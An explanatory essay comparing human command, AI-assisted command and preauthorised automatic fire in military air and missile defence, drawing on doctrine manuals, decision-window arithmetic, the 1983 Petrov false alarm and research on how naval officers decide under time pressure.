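# Speed and judgment in military defence: human command, AI assistance and fire authorised in advance

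## The decision to fire in defence and three ways to divide it

Air and missile defence means finding aircraft, missiles and drones and stopping them before they reach a ship, base or city. Warships use radar, guided missiles, rapid-fire guns and jamming. Armies use ground batteries such as the American Patriot, whose crew directs several launchers from one control cabin. At least 89 militaries operate such equipment, according to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), which catalogues the automated features of 28 systems.

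Each interception requires a decision to fire. Defenders can err by letting a weapon through or by shooting down an airliner or one of their own aircraft. Armed forces make this decision in three broad ways. In human command, people identify each target and order each engagement, using sensors and displays but no machine recommendation to fire. In AI-assisted command, software identifies targets, ranks them or proposes engagements, and a person approves each engagement. In preauthorised defence, people set the conditions for firing beforehand and the machine fires when a target meets them, usually under a supervisor who can stop it.

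Machines are attractive in military defence because they are fast, but it is less obvious when their speed improves a decision to fire and when it only makes the decision come sooner. That depends largely on which part of the job the machine speeds up, so it helps to set out the parts.

### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is the firing of a weapon at one particular target. To defend itself against an anti-ship missile flying a few metres above the waves, a warship has to detect the missile, track it, identify it, decide whether to engage it, fire, and then assess the result.

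Detection begins with a radar echo, but a single echo proves little because waves, coastlines and jamming produce echoes too. *Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001) describes sea trials in which a layer of air near the surface trapped the radar's energy, so that echoes from several hundred miles away appeared to come from nearby. All three were engineers on the US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System, which connects the sensors and short-range weapons of aircraft carriers and amphibious ships. Their paper is one of the more detailed public accounts of how such a system gets from an echo to a launch.

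Next the computer strings successive echoes into a track, the defence system's representation of a moving object. Bath (2020), in *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems*, defines a track as all the information the system holds on one object: position and velocity, broad class (aircraft, cruise missile, debris), specific type, and identity if applicable. Each track should match one real object, but when several targets fly close together, the software can attach an echo to the wrong track. The software also has to smooth the measurements. Heavy smoothing gives a steady speed and heading, which helps predict the target's position well ahead, but it lags when the target turns, whereas light smoothing follows the turn but jitters. Bath reports that most combat systems filter the same measurements differently for different jobs. The symbol on an operator's screen is thus an estimate. The US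 Navy's Aegis system can track more than 100 targets, according to the Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021).

Then a person or a machine has to work out whose object it is. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-01* (2020), a manual for air defence units, distinguishes two methods. Positive identification relies on the target's appearance, the signals it emits and whether it correctly answers an electronic friend-or-foe query. Procedural identification relies on agreed airspace rules, so an aircraft in the right corridor at the right height and time is treated as friendly. Units generally mix the two. The answer is often uncertain, and an older U.S. Army manual for the Patriot battery has six labels for it: friend, true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown and hostile.

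The decision comes fourth. In Bath's account, the track's identity, type and motion are checked against the standing rules. If the rules favour an engagement, the choice of weapon then depends on what can reach the target, how well it is likely to work and how many rounds remain.

Firing itself takes a few seconds. The system gives the missile in its launcher a common clock and set of coordinates, then ignites the motor. Some missiles then steer themselves, while others take updates or steering commands from the ship over a radio link. This difference matters if someone wants to stop a missile after launch. The U.S. Army's order "hold fire" requires a unit to stop firing and, if technically possible, to keep missiles already in flight from intercepting. "Cease fire" requires the unit to stop its firing sequence but lets missiles in flight continue.

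Last, the sensors check whether the target is still coming. If the crew can be confident that it has been destroyed, they save the next missile. If it survived, they must decide again whether to fire, with the target now closer.

The website of NAVSEA, the US Navy command that buys and maintains its ships, describes Aegis as compressing the sequence into seconds. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of student course slides from MIT, gives rough figures for Patriot: 20 seconds for detection, 10 to 60 seconds for the crew to verify and identify the target, and 20 seconds to select a launcher and load data into the missile. These are a student's estimates from open sources. Even so, the widest range is for the step in which people work out what they are looking at.

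### Rules of engagement and weapons control status

Before any of this begins, commanders have issued rules of engagement, which are orders that set out when, where and against whom a unit may use force. In air defence these include hostile criteria, the conditions under which a unit may call a track an enemy. The U.S. Army's examples vary widely. An aircraft may count as hostile if it begins to attack, appears to be in an attack posture, or fails to give the right friendly code. A drone may count as hostile if it is surveilling friendly forces. Ballistic missiles generally count as hostile because nothing else flies the way they do.

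A computer can test for a ballistic trajectory or a missing code, but somebody has to decide what "appears to be in an attack posture" means, either on the spot or in advance by turning the phrase into numbers for speed, height and heading.

On top of the rules sits the weapons control status, a standing order that tells air defence units how to treat targets whose identity is in doubt. There are three settings:

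- Weapons free: units may fire at anything that they have not positively identified as friendly.
- Weapons tight: units may fire only at targets that they have identified as hostile. This is the normal setting.
- Weapons hold: units may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order from proper higher authority.

The three statuses differ most in how they treat an unknown track. A unit may fire on it under weapons free but not under weapons tight. Under weapons hold, the unit may not fire even on an identified enemy unless it attacks or an order arrives. A commander can vary the status by area, weapon or type of aircraft, so drones might be "free" while manned aircraft are "tight".

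Weapons control status governs what a unit may shoot at. A separate setting governs who must approve the shot. In the Army's terms, control is centralised when a fire unit must ask permission for each engagement, and decentralised when a higher headquarters watches and steps in by exception. It is "autonomous" when the unit has lost all contact with headquarters and its commander takes full responsibility. Autonomous operation in this sense can be entirely human. The Joint Chiefs of Staff manual *JP 3-01* calls for authority over missile defence engagements to be delegated to the lowest practical level. The exception is defence of the US homeland against ballistic missiles, which needs positive direction under authority delegated from the president.

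### The three arrangements compared

The Avenger, a vehicle that carries short-range missiles, is a fair example of human command. The U.S. Army notes that its engagements are too urgent to wait for approval along the usual chain, and that they more commonly begin at the vehicle, based on visual identification and the weapons control status in force. The crew may be very junior, but this is still human command because people identify the target and order the shot.

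Patriot in its semi-automatic mode is AI-assisted command. The system recommends an engagement, and the crew responds. According to Bertuccelli, a tactical control officer in the cabin handles identification and decides whether to engage, while a tactical control assistant helps with the track information and fires the missile. Some of the software in this category is AI only in a loose sense. The category includes rule-based programs from the 1990s as well as modern machine learning, because the person at the console must respond to a machine's assessment in much the same way with either.

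In preauthorised defence, operators assign rules, which the Navy calls doctrine, to sectors around the ship before a fight. Prengaman and colleagues give a sample with settings for each weapon. The settings for the Rolling Airframe Missile, a short-range interceptor, require an airborne object on the ship's radar moving at 500 knots or more, an identity threshold of "unknown", and one invalid reply on the encrypted military friend-or-foe channel. They authorise two missiles and set the automation level to "auto". When a track meets every requirement and the system is confident enough that the track is real, the system orders the engagement.

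Under those entries, the target does not have to be a proven enemy. An unknown object qualifies if it approaches fast enough and answers the coded query wrongly, so the sample is closer to weapons free than to weapons tight. The sample is an illustration in a technical journal, not a ship's actual orders, but it shows what "conditions for firing" look like when an officer has to write them as fields in a form.

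| Step | Human command | AI-assisted command | Preauthorised defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the rules | Commanders, as orders to crews | Commanders, as orders to crews and settings in software | Commanders and officers, as conditions for the machine to test |
| Detect | Sensors, with operators at the display | Sensors and software | Sensors and software |
| Track | Software or operators | Software | Software |
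| Identify | People | Software proposes, a person accepts or corrects | Software, by criteria that people set beforehand |
| Decide | A person orders each engagement | Software ranks or recommends, a person approves each engagement | People decided beforehand; the machine checks the conditions and a supervisor can usually stop it |
| Fire | A person gives the firing command | The system launches after approval | The machine |
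| Assess | People, from what the sensors show | Software reports, a person approves another shot | Software, which may fire again within its limits |

The three arrangements differ mainly in identification and decision, in the middle of the table. They are more alike at the top and bottom, because computers do much of the tracking in all three, and a missile in flight guides itself or is guided by a computer no matter who approved the launch.

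### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate usually uses different terms for these systems, and a contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, gives the common definitions. With a human "in the loop", the system can apply force only after a person authorises it. With a human "on the loop", the system selects targets and fires without authorisation, but a person supervises and can override it. With a human "out of the loop", the system fires without human authorisation, supervision or intervention.

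The phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe only a person's place in the decision. Human command and AI-assisted command both put a person in the loop, although the officer forms a view from raw evidence under human command and responds to a recommendation under AI-assisted command. In preauthorised defence, people are on the loop when somebody is supervising and out of the loop when nobody is.

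Definitions of these terms also vary. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay for NATO's air power centre, Cowen and Williams (2021) define "in the loop" as complete control to start or stop the automation, and "on the loop" as control only over its planning. A supervisor with a stop button but no say over individual shots is on the loop by the Cipher Brief's definition, but arguably in the loop by Cowen and Williams's. Comparing claims about loops therefore requires checking which definition each speaker is using.

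A more useful pair of terms comes from research on supervisory control, in which a person monitors an automated process and steps in when needed. Management by consent requires the person's approval before the system acts, while management by exception lets the system act unless the person stops it. Bertuccelli maps these terms onto Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes respectively, so the same battery and crew can switch between AI-assisted and preauthorised fire by changing mode.

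The mode can also be set separately for each weapon or overridden for a single track. In the sample doctrine statement from Prengaman and colleagues, the missile and the gun are on "auto" while the decoys are on "semi-auto", so one incoming track could trigger the missile or gun automatically, while the decoys would still need approval. The U.S. Army's fire control order "engage hold", used for Patriot and the longer-range THAAD system, blocks automatic engagement of one specified track while the system otherwise stays in automatic mode. Its main purpose is to prevent a redundant shot at a target that a unit is already engaging. Whether Patriot is operating autonomously therefore depends on its mode and on the track in question.

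Armed forces also use different arrangements at the same time. The Cipher Brief gives two examples from Ukraine. The Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in drone and camera footage for people to validate. The Octopus interceptor drone is meant to bring down Russian drones without anyone approving each intercept. Avengers, which is distinct from the American Avenger missile vehicle, supports offensive targeting, so it is related to the defensive systems discussed here but isn't one of them.

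Bode and Watts doubt that putting an operator in or on the loop guarantees meaningful control. They argue that decades of automation have moved air defence operators from active control to passive supervision, and they set three conditions for meaningful control at the moment of use. The operator must understand how the system reaches its targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses, must understand the situation outside, and must be able to scrutinise the system's output instead of over-trusting it. They also want the operator to be able to abort. These conditions are demanding, and Bode and Watts are not neutral, since they favour new international law on autonomous weapons. But their conditions cover the operator's understanding and ability to question the system, which a description of who fires leaves out.

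### Judgment and processing speed

Those conditions protect judgment, which here means working out what the evidence shows, how far to trust it, and whether it justifies firing given the harm either mistake could cause. Judgment is distinct from processing speed, which is how quickly a system turns measurements into tracks, identities and firing solutions.

Suppose a track is descending towards the ship at 250 metres per second and does not answer the friend-or-foe query. A computer can calculate its speed, course and time of arrival almost at once, but these do not explain why it has not answered. The aircraft's transponder may be broken, its crew may have loaded yesterday's code, or it may be an enemy. Better evidence would settle the question, such as an answer on the radio, a match with an airline's flight plan or a turn away from the ship, but a faster computer would not make that evidence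 arrive sooner.

Bath describes the same thing from an engineer's perspective. As a target approaches, the sensors gather more measurements, so its position becomes more accurate and its identity more certain, until both meet the threshold for a successful engagement. An earlier decision relies on a less accurate position and a less certain identification.

Speed can still help judgment when it provides more evidence in the same time. Prengaman and colleagues point out that a rotating search radar detects a target only once every several seconds, and a fast missile travels a long way between detections. Their system therefore automatically passes promising tracks to a fire control radar, which measures them far more often, so confidence that a track is real rises very quickly. A faster calculation on the same echoes only gives an earlier answer, unless the crew uses the time saved to take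 another look.

Preauthorisation also relies on human judgment, but people exercise it earlier and about a class of cases rather than the one on the screen. The designers of the Ship Self-Defense System, for example, asked how often the Navy could tolerate each kind of false action, on the principle that the more damage an error could do, the rarer it had to be. A false alert to the operators is acceptable once in 24 hours. A false recommendation to fire, which a person can still reject, is acceptable once in *x* hours, where *x* is classified. False automatic fire by the ship's close-in gun is acceptable once in 10*x* hours, and a false automatic launch of a self-defence missile once in 100*x* hours. The software scores each track by the logarithm of the expected number of hours between false tracks of that quality, so one false track a day gives a score of 1.38 (log 24). It then compares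 the score with the threshold for the weapon. In a tense situation, the ship's officers can choose the "sensitive" setting over "normal", which lets the system fire sooner but slightly raises the chance of a false shot.

The scheme's score measures whether a track comes from a real object, not whether that object is a threat, so a large airliner on a steady course would score very well. Prengaman and colleagues treat firing at a real but harmless object as a separate and very serious problem that calls for automatic identification.

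### The decision window for a ship

How much judgment anyone can exercise on the spot depends on the decision window. This is the time available after detection, minus the time needed for tracking, launch and the interceptor's flight, and it is measured in seconds. A ship facing a low-flying missile is a good worked example, because the curve of the Earth limits how far away the ship can first detect the missile.

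Radar travels in nearly straight lines, so a missile close to the water stays hidden until it comes over the horizon. For a radar at height h1 and a target at height h2, both in metres, the distance in kilometres at which they come into each other's view is about

d = 4.12 × (√h1 + √h2)

The factor 4.12 comes from the geometry of a sphere, with the Earth's radius enlarged by a third because air normally bends radar waves downwards. A radar 20 metres up can detect a missile 5 metres above the sea up to about 27.6 km away.

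Now let R be the distance from the ship at which the defenders want to hit the missile, v the missile's speed and u the interceptor's speed. Then

window = (d − R)/v − R/u − tracking time − launch time

The first term is the time the missile takes to fly from the horizon to the interception point. The second is the time the interceptor takes to reach the same point, so it must launch that long before the interception. Suppose R is 5 km, u is 0.9 km per second, a reliable track takes 10 seconds to build and launch takes 5 seconds. The interceptor's flight then takes 5.6 seconds, and the three steps together use up about 20.6 seconds, whatever the threat.

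A missile travelling at 300 metres per second takes 75 seconds to cover the 22.6 km between the horizon and the interception point, which leaves about 55 seconds to decide. A missile at 1,000 metres per second takes under 23 seconds, which leaves 2 seconds. A drone at 50 metres per second leaves a little over 7 minutes.

The inputs are illustrative round numbers, but the fast missile's speed is realistic. The U.S. Army lists cruise missile speeds of up to Mach 3, roughly 1,020 metres per second at sea level, and Prengaman and colleagues use half a nautical mile per second, or about 930 metres. The 27.6 km horizon is somewhat generous. Prengaman and colleagues estimate that a ship may see a sea-skimmer from only about 10 nautical miles (18.5 km), depending on antenna height and atmospheric conditions. At their speed, the missile would take 20 seconds to travel from the horizon to the ship,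 and a manual decision alone typically takes 15. With their horizon and speed and the other values unchanged, the formula gives a window of minus 6 seconds, so the ship cannot hit the missile at 5 km even if it decides instantly. It could hit the missile at about 2.3 km at best, and Ousborne, in *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (1993), warns that debris from very short-range intercepts risks damaging the ship.

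Tracking and launch times are less certain. Bertuccelli gives 20 seconds for detection and 20 for launch preparation for Patriot, a land system designed for other targets. With those figures, the 55-second window shrinks to 30 seconds.

The 2-second figure is especially uncertain because it is a small difference between two large numbers. Raising the radar by 10 metres would increase it to 6 seconds, and requiring interception one kilometre further out would eliminate it, so it is best treated as roughly zero. The 55-second figure is more reliable. It leaves more than enough time for a 15-second manual decision, though not for an identification at the top of Bertuccelli's 10-to-60-second range.

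The horizon may be the wrong limit for the drone. Many drones return a weak echo, and if the radar picks one up only at 10 km, the 7 minutes fall to about 80 seconds. The drone's speed of 50 metres per second is also only 97 knots, so a system following the sample doctrine statement, with its 500-knot minimum, would never fire at it. The statement's conditions suit a particular enemy, and somebody has to rewrite them when the enemy changes.

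Intelligence may warn of an attack before anything crosses the horizon, which lets the crew do some of its thinking in advance. According to Bath, such warnings often identify the object, though they do not give a precise position. If the ship can abort a missile in flight, a supervisor also has the 5.6 seconds of the interceptor's flight to change their mind.

Putting the radar in the air or allowing for a second shot makes a larger difference. The table gives the formula's results for both cases and for the shorter horizon.

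| Case | Missile, 300 m/s | Missile, 1,000 m/s | Drone, 50 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case, horizon at 27.6 km | 55 s | 2 s | 7 min |
| Horizon at 18.5 km | 25 s | none (short by 7 s) | 4 min |
| Time kept for a second shot after a 5 s look | 34 s | none (short by 31 s) | 7 min |
| Radar aircraft at 3,000 m | 12 min | 3.5 min | 76 min |

A radar 3,000 metres up detects the same sea-skimmer from about 235 km, which leaves minutes even against the fast missile. That row shows the most time available, because it assumes that the attacker fires from beyond 235 km. The U.S. Army puts the range of cruise missiles at 30 to 3,000 km, and a missile fired from 30 km away at 1,000 metres per second leaves about 4 seconds, however high the radar. The ship also has to receive the aircraft's data and trust it, and Bath lists delays, biases and dropouts among the problems with networked tracks. Where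 the link works, the earlier detection is enough to move a fast missile from the preauthorised column to one where a person could approve the shot, which faster decisions alone could not do.

Allowing for a second shot, however, leaves less time to decide on the first. If a second interceptor must still be able to meet the target at 5 km, the first interception has to happen 15.6 seconds earlier. That gives the ship 5 seconds to check the result, 5 to launch again and 5.6 for the second interceptor to reach the target. Against the slower missile, the first interception must then happen at 9.7 km, and the first decision loses 21 of its 55 seconds. Against the faster missile, there is no time for a second shot.

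Defenders badly want that second chance. Bath gives a simplified formula for the probability of stopping every target in a raid, [1 − (1 − p)^n]^N, where p is the chance that one shot succeeds, n the number of shots at each target and N the number of targets. With five incoming missiles and p at 0.8, one shot at each stops the whole raid 33% of the time, two shots 82% and three shots 96%. The formula assumes that the shots are independent, which is why Bath prefers successive layers that use different technologies. Firing two interceptors together saves the time needed to check whether the first one hit. But it uses two missiles where one might have been enough, and if a jammer fools the first, it may well fool a second of the same type.

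## The case for human command

Human command takes more of the decision window than the other two arrangements, because people need time to look, talk and think. Its supporters believe this time is well spent. Ramos (2026) summarises their view in *We Shot the Wrong People*: "AI computes; it does not judge." Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues that soldiers infer intent from context and behaviour, whereas software compares its inputs with patterns it has learned. He does not expect more data or computing power to close that gap.

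Ramos's own experience is mixed. In 2009, his snipers and machine-gun team agreed with radio intercepts about where the enemy was, and he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software might have helped by flagging contradictions in the reports, but he would still leave the decision to a person. He limits his argument to ground combat and accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace.

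Warships often operate close to shore, where airliners, friendly aircraft and possible enemies share the sky. In *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense*, Calfee and Rowe (2004) argue that air defence needs human judgment and would be dangerous to automate fully because geography, weather and tactics vary so widely. Calfee was a US Navy lieutenant. He and Rowe built a computer model of an air defence team from interviews with five specialists who had 5 to 15 years' experience.

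### The chain of decision aboard ship

The team in their model has 11 people and serves on the Aegis cruiser that coordinates air defence for an aircraft carrier and its escorts. It works in the combat information centre, a room of consoles for sensors, weapons and communications. When an unknown aircraft appears, the decision passes through the room roughly like this:

1. The radar systems controller detects and tracks the aircraft, while an electronic warfare officer listens for its radar emissions, which can reveal its type.
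2. The identification supervisor sends the electronic friend-or-foe challenge and, when directed, starts radio queries and warnings.
3. The ship's anti-air warfare coordinator manages the identification and passes the result up. In effect the coordinator recommends, because the force tactical action officer has the final say on what the aircraft is.
4. The force tactical action officer decides whether to release weapons, and the force anti-air warfare coordinator orders ships to fire.
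5. The missile systems supervisor fires, but only under orders.

On a ship that is defending only itself, the commanding officer and the tactical action officer make the main decisions. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, list what the officers' team may have to do before it fires: issue warnings, illuminate the aircraft with radar, check the airspace, ready the self-defence weapons and report to the group commander. Several of these steps also produce evidence. For example, a warning gives an innocent pilot a reason to answer or turn away, and the crew can watch whether the pilot does either.

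One example in Calfee and Rowe's simulation sets the first radio query at 30 nautical miles and the warning at 20. An airliner flying straight at the ship at 450 knots would cover those 10 miles in 80 seconds and reach the ship 2 minutes 40 seconds after the warning. The crew has up to four minutes in which a reply or a change of course could alter the decision, minus the time the ship's missile needs.

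A doubt can stop the process at almost any point. The aircraft may send a valid reply to the friend-or-foe challenge, the watchstander who monitors friendly aircraft may recognise it as one of them, or the electronic warfare officer may report emissions typical of a commercial aircraft. The tactical action officer can decline to release weapons even if nobody objects. This protection depends on people speaking up and somebody senior listening, so the 11 people involved are not fully independent checks.

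### What people know that sensors do not measure

Much of what an officer brings to the decision is knowledge of what happened before the track appeared. A U.S. Naval Institute article describes a dispute in the Persian Gulf in 1988, when the cruiser Vincennes ordered another American warship to fall in behind an Iranian one. An officer protested by radio because he felt the move would inflame the situation.

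A fellow officer, Captain Carlson, later described the encounter from the Iranian side. By his account, the Iranian captain was legally searching a ship. Less than two months earlier, American forces had sunk half the Iranian Navy, and the US government had since made strong statements about protecting neutral shipping. Now an Aegis cruiser was bearing down on him, a frigate was joining it, and an American reconnaissance aircraft was due overhead. A sensor could have detected any preparations to fire, but an officer who knew this history might have recognised that the Iranian captain was making them out of fear.

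No designer could have put those two months into the software years before. This is one reason to take seriously Bode and Watts's argument that control at the moment of use matters more than control during research and development.

Flight schedules are a weaker example, because a computer can store a timetable too. People have an advantage mainly when the records conflict, such as when a scheduled flight is late, outside its corridor and silent on the radio. They can also get better evidence. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System*, note that calling a track a threat may mean assuming it carries a weapon, and that a commander can send a friendly aircraft to check.

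People can also decide not to fire when the other side's behaviour looks alarming. The Los Angeles Times (2008) reported that Iranian boats buzzed three American warships for nearly an hour, and that all three captains judged the behaviour bizarre but not hostile in intent. The captains knew that either firing or holding fire could be a deadly mistake. An Iraqi missile attack had killed 37 sailors on the frigate Stark in 1987, and a year later the Vincennes had shot down an airliner with 290 people aboard. The Navy criticised the Stark's captain for doing too little and the Vincennes's captain for doing too much. Still, restraint is easier during an hour-long encounter with boats than when a missile is a minute away.

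### The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

The best-known example of a person overruling a machine's warning took place shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, in a Soviet bunker south of Moscow. An alarm sounded as satellites signalled the launch of one American nuclear missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker, where staff checked such warnings before forwarding them to the main early-warning centre. In less than five minutes, he correctly judged that the alarm was false.

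*Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) traces the error to sunlight. At that hour the satellite, the sun and a missile field in Montana lay in one line, and high clouds probably reflected sunlight that looked like the hot exhaust of rising missiles. Soviet engineers had chosen the satellite's low viewing angle to reduce stray sunlight, but this time it had the opposite effect.

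Petrov doubted the warning mainly because it showed only five missiles, and he expected an American attack to involve a great many. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was fairly new, according to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017). Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radar, a more reliable source, showed nothing unusual.

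The radar probably mattered less when Petrov made his decision than it did afterwards. Forden and colleagues estimate that radar gave up to 15 minutes' warning and satellites perhaps 30, so the radars could not have detected real warheads until about 15 minutes after launch. Petrov had made up his mind long before that. In an account held by the National Security Archive, he describes "a funny feeling in my gut", and he could relax only about 23 minutes later, when the supposed missiles should already have landed.

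Petrov's decision shows that a person can reject a false warning by using knowledge that the warning system lacks, though a single case cannot establish how often people manage this. Even if only half of the officers who might have been on duty would have doubted the alarm, there was an even chance that one of them would be on duty that night. An officer who dismissed every alarm out of habit would also have been right, but would have been useless in a real attack. Petrov reasoned better than that, but he relied on an assumption about American plans, and his reasoning would have failed if the United States had launched a small surprise strike on Soviet headquarters.

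He could also wait, because the radars would soon provide a second check and other commanders would have had to act before any launch. Soviet forces at the time were organised mainly to retaliate after an attack had landed, so the popular story that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war is probably exaggerated. A ship's crew facing a missile has less time to question a warning. Soviet officers were not reliably cautious, and people also made the decision to shoot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes that the Soviet military had shot down the airliner only three weeks earlier.

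### How experienced officers decide

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues began their research on experienced decision makers with firefighting commanders. Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, describes their first study, which covered 156 decision points in more than 30 incidents. The commanders made over 80% of their decisions in less than a minute. The researchers had expected them to compare at least a couple of options, but the commanders reported that they hadn't compared any.

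Klein explains this with the recognition-primed decision model. An experienced person recognises the situation as a familiar kind. That recognition suggests which cues matter, what should happen next, which goals are reasonable and what people normally do. If there is time, the person imagines carrying out the usual response, and acts if it seems to work. If it doesn't, they adjust it or move on to the next most typical response. They look for the first workable option, not necessarily the best one. When something violates their expectations, they stop and try to build a story that accounts for all the evidence. Petrov's reaction fits this part of the model, since five missiles did not match the attack he had trained for.

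Naval officers work in a similar way. For *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993) interviewed 31 experienced Aegis personnel about 14 real incidents and identified 183 decisions, of which 103 were about working out what was happening. The officers arrived at 95% of their options for action through recognition, and they compared several options in only 5% of their decisions about what to do. Morrison and colleagues, drawing on the same line of research, report that 87% of the information handling in situation assessment involved matching features to earlier experience, and another 12% involved building a story to explain the evidence.

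These findings support the case for human command because they show that experts can decide without long deliberation. But they also make Ramos's contrast between officers and software less clear, because officers under time pressure mostly match what they see to patterns they have learned, which is close to what he says software does. The distinctively human contribution may lie mostly in the smaller share of cases where someone notices that the pattern doesn't fit.

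Recognition also depends on relevant experience. A fire commander goes to many fires and soon learns whether a decision worked. Few naval officers have ever faced an incoming missile, so they learn most of their patterns from exercises. If the fast, silent aircraft in those exercises is always hostile, they will learn to expect that. The research can't show how good the resulting decisions are. Klein acknowledges that this field treats experts' strategies as the standard because it studies tasks with no agreed right answer. The interviews also rely on people's memories of how they decided.

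Other work by Navy researchers found many mistakes. Morrison and colleagues report that in simulations of crowded coastal waters, experienced teams confused track 7003 with track 7033 and remembered descending aircraft as climbing. Some teams kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of later information. Hutchins and colleagues found that most errors in their early experiments were omissions, such as failing to take defensive measures. They also cite a study in which trained air defence personnel showed confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that supports an existing belief. The scenarios were deliberately stressful, so they don't give an everyday error rate, but they are a fair test for this kind of job.

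### Buying time without automating the decision

If people decide badly when rushed, supporters of human command would rather reduce the rush than let a machine decide, and defenders have several ways to do so. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026), a report on a hearing in Washington in September 2026, shows that the worry about pace is current.

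Earlier detection gives the most time, as the airborne radar did in the worked example of the fast sea-skimming missile. The Soviet satellites served a similar purpose and were supposed to double the warning time, but they also produced the false alarm. Extra minutes help less if the evidence that comes with them is poor. The Soviet Union apparently responded by adding a satellite in a different orbit. This gave later duty officers better evidence, because the American missile fields could be viewed from two very different angles and sunlight could produce a false reading from only one of them at a time.

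Jamming and decoys give a crew more time to decide whether to fire, because using them by mistake does little harm. The crew can jam an incoming missile's radar, or confuse it with chaff, a cloud of reflective strips, before anyone is sure what is approaching. If the track turns out to be an airliner, its passengers are unharmed. The crew can still require stronger evidence before launching a missile of its own.

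Layered defences make it less dangerous to wait. Suppose a ship has an outer and an inner layer, each with an 80% chance of stopping a missile, and the crew thinks there is a 10% chance that a track is hostile. The track's identity will be clear by the time it reaches the inner layer. If the crew fires at long range, it has a 72% chance of destroying a harmless aircraft (0.9 × 0.8). Waiting raises the chance that a missile hits the ship from 0.4% to 2%, and most people would accept that. If the chance that the track is hostile is 90%, waiting raises the chance of a hit from 3.6% to 18%, which makes the case for firing early much stronger. The numbers are invented and the layers may not fail independently, but the example shows why a second layer is most useful to a crew that is unsure.

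Hardening reduces the damage done by a missile that gets through, so commanders can insist on better identification before they fire. An air base, for example, can put aircraft in concrete shelters and spread its fuel over several sites. Ships have less scope for hardening; two missiles nearly sank the USS Stark. A city cannot move its population into shelters every time a radar operator is unsure, although good warning helps.

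All of these measures cost money, and an attacker can work around some of them by firing from closer in or sending more missiles. A machine could also use the extra minutes to collect more measurements before deciding. The measures support human command only if people do something useful with the time, such as making a radio call or sending an aircraft to look.

### Attacks too fast for anyone

Some attacks still leave no useful time. Calfee and Rowe want people to keep the decision, but accept that modern anti-ship missiles can arrive before a team can communicate and react correctly. Their specialists estimated the maximum time a single officer would take to decide, excluding any discussion with the team, at 30 seconds for a cautious officer, 20 for a balanced one and 10 for an aggressive one. In the simulation, every time up to the maximum is equally likely. With a 2-second window, the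 aggressive officer would therefore decide in time in one case out of five, and the cautious officer in one out of fifteen.

The objection is strongest for fast sea-skimming missiles that a ship first detects with its own radar, and for missiles fired from very close. It also applies to saturation, an attack with more targets at once than the defenders can handle. In the worked example, the slower missile left 55 seconds, which is enough for a single officer to make three manual decisions in a row, but not a fourth if four missiles arrived together. The objection does not apply to a lone aircraft, a slow drone detected in good time, or a missile that an airborne radar detects from far away.

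Supporters of human command can accept automatic fire against the fastest missiles without weakening their case much. An object flying just above the waves at 1,000 metres per second is not an airliner, and an officer's knowledge of politics or flight schedules would add little. But automatic fire, once switched on, also applies to everything else that meets the conditions for firing.

A high minimum speed for automatic fire would limit the damage. With a floor of 600 metres per second, the system would not fire on airliners, which cruise at around 250 metres per second, and the crew would still decide whether to fire on slower missiles. In the base case, a missile at the floor speed leaves the crew about 17 seconds, just enough for a manual decision. If the ship's radar horizon is only 18.5 km, the floor has to fall to about 380 metres per second to give the crew at least 15 seconds for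 the missiles below it. That is still well above an airliner's normal speed, but a friendly fighter can fly faster.

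## The case for AI that advises and a person who decides

Many of the mistakes that Navy researchers recorded in crowded simulations were slips of memory or attention, such as confusing two track numbers. Software is well suited to preventing such slips, which is the first argument for AI-assisted command. Supporters expect that if machines do the searching and calculating, the crew will spend more of the decision window deciding whether to fire and less working out what is on the screen.

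Senior officials make broader claims about war in general. According to the Czech news site natoaktual.cz, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools can cut work that took hours or days to seconds, and that people will always decide what to shoot and when. *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (Hunder, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian official who expects the advantage to go to the side whose system has more data, understands it better and proposes solutions. In air defence, the argument depends on five particular functions.

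### From sensor reports to a ranked list

The first is merging sensor reports. A radar, a camera and a microphone may all pick up the same drone, and the software has to recognise that it is one drone and not three. This is difficult partly because sound arrives late. It takes about 9 seconds to travel 3 km, and a drone flying at 50 metres per second covers about 440 metres in that time, so the microphone gives the direction of a place the drone has already left. The software must correct for the delay before it compares the sound with the radar track. If it merges two drones into one, nobody fires at the second, and if it counts one drone as two, the crew may waste an interceptor.

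People could not make these corrections by hand across a large network. NDTV's *US Turns To Ukrainian Counter Drone Tech After Iran Attacks*, a syndicated news report, describes a network in Ukraine with more than 10,000 acoustic sensors. Merging sensor data is also most useful when the sensors cover each other's gaps. In *The Role of Airborne Early Warning & Control Platforms*, Suorsa draws on the 2026 Iran war to argue that radar aircraft are critical to defence against attack drones.

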